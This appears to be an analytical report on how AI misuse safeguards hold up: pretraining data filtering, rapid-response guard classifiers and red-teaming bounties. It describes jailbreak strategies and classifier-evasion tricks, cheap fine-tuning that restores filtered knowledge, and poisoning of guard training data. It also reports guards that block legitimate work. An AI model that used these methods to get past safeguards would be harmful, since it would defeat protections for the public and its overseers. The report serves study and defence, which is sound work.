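The model trained with confinement needed 350 fine-tuning steps, or 92 million tokens, to relearn biology. A model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same amount. Confinement therefore lasted no longer than the best filter, but it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects and required about 5% more computing.

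Reserving part of a model for unwanted knowledge and then deleting that part is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering the training data. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data, and the model would have learned from them as usual. With the reserved part, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part too, once it has started to specialise in Spanish.

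*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters with several removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject from the training data. One training run is enough for every combination of modules, so a company could keep the virology module for vetted researchers on its own servers and delete it from the weights it publishes.

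### The price of teaching it back

The strongest evidence that filtering doesn't last comes from biology models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on the amino acid sequences of proteins, some with viral proteins included and some without. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost between $47 and $79. The restored model was slightly worse at other proteins, but that probably wouldn't matter to an attacker.

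Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as training their models resisted, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figure as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. One such run takes about ten chip-hours, or $50, and O'Brien and colleagues don't really dispute that this is cheap.

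Their case for filtering rests on the price of the data. The WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues think a good dataset for a real attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, although nobody has measured how good the data has to be. If they are right, the safeguard is far stronger than it appears from the $50 figure. The protein result is close to the worst case, because an attacker can simply download the missing sequences from public databases.

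Another weakness of data as a barrier is that it can be reused. Once someone has assembled and posted a good dataset on a subject, it works against every model trained without that subject, including future models.

### Ways round the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models did well because they could still use information in the prompt that they had not learned in training. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what it was missing. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the documents.

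O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can search for the information gains less from the model, since a person could read the same pages. This argument works well for a single fact but is weaker for a task that involves combining hundreds of papers, because the attacker mainly lacks the time and patience to read them, and the model can do that reading. Rathi and Radford add that a hosted model without the knowledge has to reason at length about the subject, which gives a guard classifier more text to flag.

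A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional scraps in its English web pages, and they worry that much larger models could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. The protein models offer some evidence that a model can make up for missing data. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much better the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The model trained without viral proteins still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered one, presumably by applying what it had learned from other proteins.

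Both studies report that filtering becomes more effective with scale, in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. But larger filtered models can still be more dangerous than smaller ones even as that gap widens, and safety depends on the absolute level of danger. None of the filtered models discussed here has more than 7 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a model that reasons far better would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out.

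Filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, a filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes text very aggressively and the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remains.

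Classifiers don't help with dangers that nobody has recognised yet. If a harmless-looking paper is found to be dangerous only after the training run, every released copy of the model will already have learned from it. Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable module has the same limit, because the paper's contents won't be in that module.

### Where the approach is plausible

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are ways of behaving, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents will usually get the facts wrong. But a model doesn't need rare documents to produce insults. Two earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and sometimes found the resulting models easier to attack, possibly because a model needs some examples of bad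 behaviour to recognise it. Filtering is therefore a poor defence against harassment, fraud or propaganda, which need little more than fluent writing.

Cyberattacks are a harder case. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* separates cybersecurity text from other text, and Lee and colleagues slowed the relearning of cybersecurity questions. But finding a flaw in a program is different from predicting text about hacking or answering questions on it. It takes much the same skill as fixing a flaw, so a developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still have a model that reads code well enough to attack it. Removing that skill would also remove much of what customers pay for.

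Filtering makes most sense for knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where the dangerous details are specialised and few honest users need them. Even there, it protects best when the details are hard to find elsewhere and no comparable unfiltered model is available. For models trained directly on genetic or protein sequences, the missing data can usually be downloaded for free, so filtering delays misuse very little.

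## How do safeguards that learn from new attacks work, and do they keep up?

Filtering the training data does little to prevent fraud or cyberattacks. A provider that hosts its model can instead screen requests with a guard classifier and retrain it whenever a new attack gets through. Peng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as *rapid response*, and others have since tested it over longer periods and put it into commercial use. These guards keep up well with attacks that recur and change gradually, but they do much worse against attacks unlike those they were trained on and against attackers who need to succeed only once.

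### From a new attack to a new guard

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, updates the guard it sells to businesses running chatbots. Some of them work at Sangfor, so the company is reporting on its own product. Each update has six steps.

1. Someone notices the attack. Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, their own red-teaming, research papers and online forums, and a program searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. An attack that works without anyone noticing never enters the process.
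2. A person confirms the attack, describes it and supplies at least 30 examples. If this person mistakes a harmless trend for an attack, the new guard will learn to block it.
3. Language models write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. If these stay too close to the original examples, the guard learns only to recognise particular wordings.
4. The guard trains on the new conversations. It may lose earlier protection or start to block too much.
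5. Automatic tests check the guard on the new attack and on earlier ones. They can't find a fault that no test example covers.
6. Sangfor puts the new guard into service. Until then, the attack still works against every customer.

The search program in the first step converts each conversation *x* into a list of numbers φ(x), in such a way that conversations with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the ten training conversations closest to *x* and averages their distances from it:

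s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))],

where x′ runs over those ten. A high score means that the guard has never trained on anything similar. The program keeps the conversations that score higher than 99% of the training data does, groups them by subject, and alerts the staff when a group reaches 30. Without that minimum, they would have to read every odd conversation. But a careful attacker who sends only 20 messages on a new subject won't trigger an alert.

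The tests in the fifth step use the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives (legitimate requests that the guard blocks):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Sangfor scores a guard on how many harmful requests it blocks, how many it misses and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. A perfect score is 100. A new version goes into service if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training conversations. Anything in between gets an extra stage of training by trial and reward. After two failures, a person takes over.

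The five-point limit applies only to the drop from one version to the next. A guard could lose four points on an old threat in each of five updates and pass every test, despite losing 20 points in total.

Confirming the threat and preparing the examples takes about two hours, writing the conversations takes five, checking them takes three, and training takes six, for a total of 16 hours. The extra training stage adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for each threat. But customers are exposed for longer than 16 hours, because the 16 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the attack or the final review before release.

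### Learning a family of attacks from one example

Writing variants is the step that lets a guard stop attacks it has not seen. Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much it helps. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading up to it over several messages, and ran each one on 100 harmful requests to collect examples. They then tested the updated guard on the same strategies with 100 new requests, and on modified versions with another 100. A modified version might use a different cipher. The attacks targeted three chatbots, including GPT-4o, each protected by a guard called Llama Guard 2.

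A language model produces each variant by reading one successful attack, summarising its strategy and writing a similar attack for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues tried to generate 1,000 variants per strategy, then fine-tuned the guard on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts. Many of the variants failed to reproduce the strategy, but fine-tuning from one example of each strategy still cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get past the safeguard) by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on the modified ones.

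Attacks succeeded far less often when the guard trained on more variants. The success rate, averaged over both kinds of test, was about 12% when the guard trained only on copies of the original examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the modified ones, as one would expect of rules that match particular wordings.

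The updated guard blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger on other requests, because the guard trained on harmless prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

The researchers also chose the modified strategies in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works might find ways to exploit it.

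### How fast a guard decays without updates

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked how well detectors performed as attacks changed over ten months. Its dataset combines 19,650 harmless prompts that people sent to a public chatbot with about 3,900 jailbreaks, all dated between February and December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks, unlike the harmless prompts, are not real traffic. Piet and colleagues got 3,000 of them by drawing ten a day from 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They favoured jailbreaks with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. The dates of these prompts therefore reflect when a jailbreak was popular on the website, which is only a rough guide to when people used it. Another 900 or so jailbreaks came from forums and similar sites.

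They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. They set its threshold to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, which would be 1,000 a day for a service that receives a million of them daily. Without updates, the detector missed 4.2% of the jailbreaks overall and 5.5% in the last month. A detector that retrained every week missed 0.3%.

The weekly updates needed no new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts as harmful or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. A detector updated this way did as well as one trained on correct labels for every prompt.

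Retraining a detector on its own labels works when attacks change slowly. Suppose the detector blocks anything that scores above 0.5. It gives a known jailbreak 0.99 and a reworded version 0.8, so it correctly labels the reworded version an attack. After retraining, it gives that version 0.99 too, and a further rewording that would once have scored 0.4 may now score 0.8. But if attackers jump to an attack that scores 0.1, the detector labels it harmless and then learns to let it through.

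The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. All the set-ups except the one in the last row retrained on every new prompt.

| Starting data and updates | No updates | Updates with own labels | Updates with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week, then weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week, then monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
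| One week, then every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month, then weekly on the least certain half | 2.0% | 2.2% | not tested |

With too little starting data, the detector made early mistakes and then trained on them. Training only on the prompts it was least certain about took less computation, but the detector is also most likely to label those prompts wrongly. Piet and colleagues ran most of these set-ups only once, and the 2.0% in the first row has a margin of error of two percentage points. The table is therefore good evidence that the benefit of self-labelling can disappear, but weaker evidence that self-labelling can make a detector worse than one that is never updated.

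The weekly detector also did badly on two kinds of computer-generated attack missing from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Everything else in the test was a single message written by a person. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get round it.

### Results from a guard in service

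Sangfor's guard has faced real attacks since April 2026. Over two months, 15 new threats each required an update. Once a person had confirmed the threat, the system completed 14 of the updates without further help. The remaining update was for an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the training conversations were weak in such languages, and the staff took over after two failures.

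Ming and colleagues describe six of the updates in detail. They use F1 scores to compare Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard with eight static guards of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters.

| New threat | Sangfor's guard before the updates | Best of the eight static guards | Sangfor's guard after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 27.1 | 99.1 |
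| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 88.8 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 84.2 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 78.4 | 97.0 |

The comparison with the static guards favours Sangfor because it picked threats that had got past its own guard, tested mainly on its own customers' traffic, and then trained only its own guard to stop them. American companies had little reason to train their guards to recognise what counts as misinformation about territorial sovereignty in China. Comparing Sangfor's guard before and after the updates is fairer, and it shows a large improvement.

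The results on other tests are more mixed. Ming and colleagues also tested the updated guard on published attacks that Sangfor's system had not trained on. It did well, but on a role-play attack it scored 97.1, slightly below the smallest static guard's 97.8. On XSTest, a public test of general screening, it scored 82.7, while the best static guard scored 92.6. Sangfor's results therefore show that a small guard can quickly learn specific new threats, but they do not show that it is better than larger guards at everything.

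### When the attackers adapt too

A guard's score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against adaptive attacks, which people or programs adjust after studying the defence. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested several guards against two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts based on the defended model's replies.

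Their own defence, SED, learns without changing the model's weights. After an AI agent finishes a task, SED calls the same model again to read the whole record and judge whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a rule that describes what to look for and how to respond, then merges it with an existing rule or files it under a more general one. Before each new task, SED adds the three most relevant rules, and the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions.

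The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier, and SafeHarbor looks up safety rules in a stored collection.

| Model and attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
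| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of direct requests on DeepSeek from 25.9% to 2.8%, but it gave almost no protection against AutoDAN-Turbo. SED did far better on DeepSeek, the easiest of the three models to attack. Its advantage was smaller on the other two, and on Kimi K3 it beat SafeHarbor by only two to three percentage points.

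As in Peng and colleagues' experiment, generalising from past attacks made a large difference. When the DeepSeek agent had only records of past attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it 42.3% of the time. Turning the records into rules lowered this to 28.1%, and organising the rules into families lowered it to 17.8%.

To measure how much continued updating adds, Le and colleagues used X-Teaming to attack GLM-5.2 with a long series of harmful requests, and in one version they stopped SED from learning after the first 100. Over the series, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the rules frozen after those 100 requests, and 9.4% with continued learning. Most of the benefit came from the early rules. The test used only one series and one attacker, so later updates could matter more against a new kind of attack.

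SED learns only from attacks that succeed, so it shares rapid response's weakness against attackers who need only one answer.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

Updating a guard classifier can make it forget old attacks, just as fine-tuning a chatbot can weaken its refusals. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that existing remedies have considerably reduced forgetting but offer no formal guarantees. Majumdar and Chavan's proof that a defender eventually finishes depends on such a guarantee.

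Sangfor addresses this by training every version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept. This seems to work. After the sixth update, the guard's score on each of the five earlier threats in the table was no more than 0.6 points below its score when it first learned that threat. Starting from the base model also lets Sangfor discard a bad version without carrying its faults into the next one.

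The evidence for lighter updates is weaker. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a single guard for ten attacks in turn and reported that the guard blocked every test example of each. The paper concludes that the guard remembers earlier attacks, but it tested the guard after each update on the attack just learned, which can't show whether the guard still blocked the first attack after learning the tenth.

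Written rules avoid this kind of forgetting because adding one doesn't change the model's weights. But SED picks only three rules per task, plus their more general parents, so an old rule may still be stored but never be given to the agent.

### Blocking more legitimate requests

An unfamiliar threat can cause a guard to block too much as well as too little. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling but blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play.

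Sangfor tries to correct this with harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. For gambling, these include requests for material that discourages it, so that the guard can't do well in training by blocking every request about gambling. The system also keeps every example that is hard for the current guard, and adds easy ones mainly of whichever type, harmful or harmless, the guard already handles well. With this mixture, the guard updated for gambling caught 98.9% of harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones. When Ming and colleagues trained the guard on the hard examples alone, it blocked 8.8% of harmless requests and missed more harmful ones.

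Sangfor's rule for releasing an update doesn't guarantee such a good result. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the new guard blocks all the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Its F1 score is 2,000/2,100, or 95.2%, so it passes despite blocking a tenth of the harmless requests. Piet and colleagues fix the false positive rate first and then count missed attacks, which is safer because real traffic contains far more harmless requests than attacks.

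False positives can build up as SED learns. Le and colleagues took rules that SED had learned from harmful tasks and gave them to an agent doing harmless ones. The agent's refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%, and its score on the tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. The judge marked some tasks with legitimate goals as harmful because they included a suspicious step, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network, and the new rules then blocked similar work. Freezing the rules limited the damage, so a provider may sometimes do better by holding updates until someone has reviewed them.

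### Poisoned feedback

If a guard learns from its users' traffic, an attacker can use that traffic to train it badly. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1% of the training examples could make a guard block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a chosen feature. The guard missed such jailbreaks even when they used strategies it had been trained to stop. According to the paper, production systems, including the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic applies to some of its more capable models, use the method it attacked.

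One percent of a batch the size of Sangfor's would be only 40 examples. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to prevent poisoning. This should stop crude attempts, but Ming and colleagues did not test it against a deliberate attack. The person also sees only the original evidence, while AI models write and check the thousands of conversations that follow.

Systems that label their own data are more exposed to tampering, because nobody reviews what enters the training set. Piet and colleagues' good results depend on attackers not interfering. In SED, a false judgement becomes a written rule that can affect many later tasks. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted memories that compromised self-updating agents across sessions, but they don't report testing SED against such an attack.

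### Attacks that nobody notices

An update can't begin until an attack is detected, and harmful requests that look ordinary may go unnoticed. AdaptiveGuard starts an update when an input looks unusual, but in Ming and colleagues' comparison, neither kind of misinformation triggered one. After the other updates, it still scored only 18.8 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Sangfor's own system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could miss a harmful plan spread over a long conversation.

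One remedy is to look for the effects of a jailbreak instead of its wording. Piet and colleagues call their version *active monitoring*.

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer. If the answer looks harmful, the system examines the prompt.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The system puts ten other harmful questions in its place, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
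4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% of one kind of computer-generated attack and 79% of the other, counting only prompts that had produced harmful answers. The weekly detector had caught 10% and 14%. Active monitoring was less accurate than the weekly detector on the ordinary jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, who can add new attacks to the detector's training data.

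It still depends on the moderation tool recognising a harmful answer. An attacker who asks for several innocent-looking pieces and combines them later would probably escape it.

### Dependence on a maintainer

Someone has to keep paying to renew a safeguard. Sangfor's updates are fairly cheap. Each takes about two hours of staff time and six hours on eight high-end chips. The training costs about $190 at roughly $4 per chip-hour, the price implied by Maiwald and colleagues' figures for biology models. The models that write and check the conversations cost extra, as do monitoring the traffic and reviewing each release.

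Training also takes more computing over time, because developers keep old examples to prevent forgetting. Sangfor started with about 200,000 examples and keeps 2,000 to 2,800 from each update. If new threats continue to arrive at a rate of 15 every two months, the collection will double in about a year, and each update will then take about twice as much computing. Piet and colleagues had the same problem and warn that it could make retraining too expensive over several years.

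The cost-saving methods that Piet and colleagues tried had drawbacks. A smaller model missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks when retrained on correct labels, but 5.4% when retrained on its own labels, so the provider would save on computing but spend more on people to supply correct labels. SED avoids retraining, but the provider has to pay for a judge to read every completed task.

If the maintainer stops updating the guard, it becomes a fixed safeguard. Piet and colleagues' detector, trained only once, lost effectiveness slowly and still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month of the test. A provider shouldn't count on this, because the attackers in that test weren't trying to beat the detector. Attackers who are trying have as much time as they need to find a way past a guard that doesn't change.

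## How long do deployed safeguards hold against expert testers?

Developers find out how long a safeguard lasts by paying for *red-teaming*, in which authorised testers attack a system so that its maker can fix the weaknesses they find. Testers now need hours to break the best-defended systems, up from minutes in the past. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that works with most of the leading developers, has broken every system it has reported testing.

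### A red-teaming cycle

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a guarded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first five steps below come from that programme.

1. **Scope.** Anthropic wrote ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It asked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten.
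2. **Access.** It invited 405 of 800 applicants, let them use the guarded model and described the system's architecture to them.
3. **Hours.** About 183 people took an active part. From usage logs and surveys, Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.
4. **Reward.** A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.
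5. **Report.** Testers submitted their answers, and a language model compared each one with what a model without safeguards would say. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well. For most of the programme, testers could try once more after learning which answers had passed.
6. **Repair.** The developer reproduces the attack, then retrains a classifier, changes a threshold or fixes a fault in the software.
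7. **Retest.** The developer repeats the attack against the repaired system and checks that older attacks still fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) commits the company to the last two steps for every reported jailbreak. Those steps don't always go as planned. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI responded with several updates. A configuration problem then kept UK AISI from verifying the final version, so the public record doesn't show whether the safeguards held.

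### What an hour of testing measures

Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a jailbreak gets a full answer for each step with probability 0.6, roughly what the best tester in the bounty achieved. The chance of ten full answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Simon Willison objected on his blog that a partial jailbreak would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point, because an attacker with some training may be missing only one step, and a count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure that risk.

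The hours needed to find a way past a safeguard are a practical measure of its survival time *T* in terms of attacker effort. Published figures count these hours differently. The 4,720 hours in the bounty are the combined effort of 183 people, who spent about 26 hours each and mostly made no progress. UK AISI reports how long its own experts took to succeed. A crowd like the bounty's may never get as far as one expert who spends 200 hours, because its members repeat each other's early mistakes.

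Several other things change the number without any change in the safeguard.

How long a safeguard holds depends most obviously on the tester's skill, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its staff to break one. Whether testers share attacks matters at least as much, since an attack that took a month to invent may take ten minutes to copy. Pay affects who takes part and when they stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they paid testers once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

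A tester's access can make the job easier than it would be for a criminal. The tester may know how the defence is built and get quick feedback on whether an answer is any good. A criminal might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to learn whether they work.

Human hours are harder to interpret when testers use software, because the count leaves out the automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused them. OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years.

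Xander Davies, who heads that red team, describes time to attack as a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. It is still more informative than recording whether his team can break a system, because so far the team always has.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The system tested in Anthropic's bounty used two classifiers to guard the model. One checked the user's prompt. The other estimated, after each token of the model's answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

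Both learned from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each entry, and other programs translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The design suits renewal because Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding an entry to the list and generating new training data.

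None of the 113 reports that testers submitted answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the higher scores came from very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected terms, so those scores partly reflect weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

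One report did seem to describe a completely successful attack. A software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer, and Anthropic didn't count this as a break of the classifiers. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but an attacker could still exploit the fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute, to block information about chemical weapons. Its refusal rate was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it took 23.7% more compute to run. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, not with the thousands of hours of human testing that the prototype received. It stopped over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the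 model alone.

A run of 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak does not mean that the next one is thousands of hours away. If testers found one every 1,600 hours on average, at a constant rate, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would still be e^(−4,720/1,600), or about 5%.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a separate, public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

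Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

This is a fairly direct measurement of how long a fixed safeguard lasts under heavy attack, because Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic says that in normal service it would have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and might have updated the system. The participants also had an automatic grader that immediately showed whether an answer was good enough.

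The five-day delay is hard to interpret because Anthropic first offered prize money on the third day, including $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. The breaks came three days later, and nobody can tell whether they resulted from accumulated practice or from the money attracting more skilled people.

### The successor

Further testing of the two-classifier design revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier didn't detect it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which didn't have access to the question, didn't flag it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such tricks also make the model less competent. On a set of hard science questions, one trick lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The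 difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

They first replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. This was better able to catch disguised answers but needed 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier in front of it to read everything and pass on only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. Frequent false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because it only refers exchanges onwards and doesn't refuse them.

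Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*, which uses the activations that the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers fixed in training, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training averages the total over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

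The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, and a full classifier also checks those exchanges. The system then combines the two scores before converting them to probabilities, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone.

Anthropic ran bounties on all four systems. The table counts a break as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

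| System | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks in the bounty | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | None | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000, after 30 hours | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

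The savings in computing are clearly large. The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were so few breaks. If the last two systems were equally strong, a result at least as favourable to the final one would occur by chance about half the time. Taken together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk breaks in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 22. That is reasonable evidence that the newer systems are better, provided the breaks were independent, which they may not be if one tester found several. These counts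 provide very little evidence about which of the three is best.

Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is about one every half minute, which suggests that they used scripts for much of the testing.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A company that relied only on its bounty would have thought that nobody had broken the system.

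### From minutes to hours

The best-known figures on how safeguards have changed over time come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compares two leading systems released six months apart during 2024 and 2025. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and over seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

Part of that increase arose because an attack that worked on the first system was already public. The team took ten minutes to find and apply it, while the second system required a new attack. The 40-fold rise in this team's effort therefore does not show that the second system was 40 times as hard to break from scratch.

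The gains are also uneven. Davies says his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the improvement to companies' spending on defences, mainly against biological misuse.

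Its results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks.

- In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
- In the spring, its testers took about six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps.
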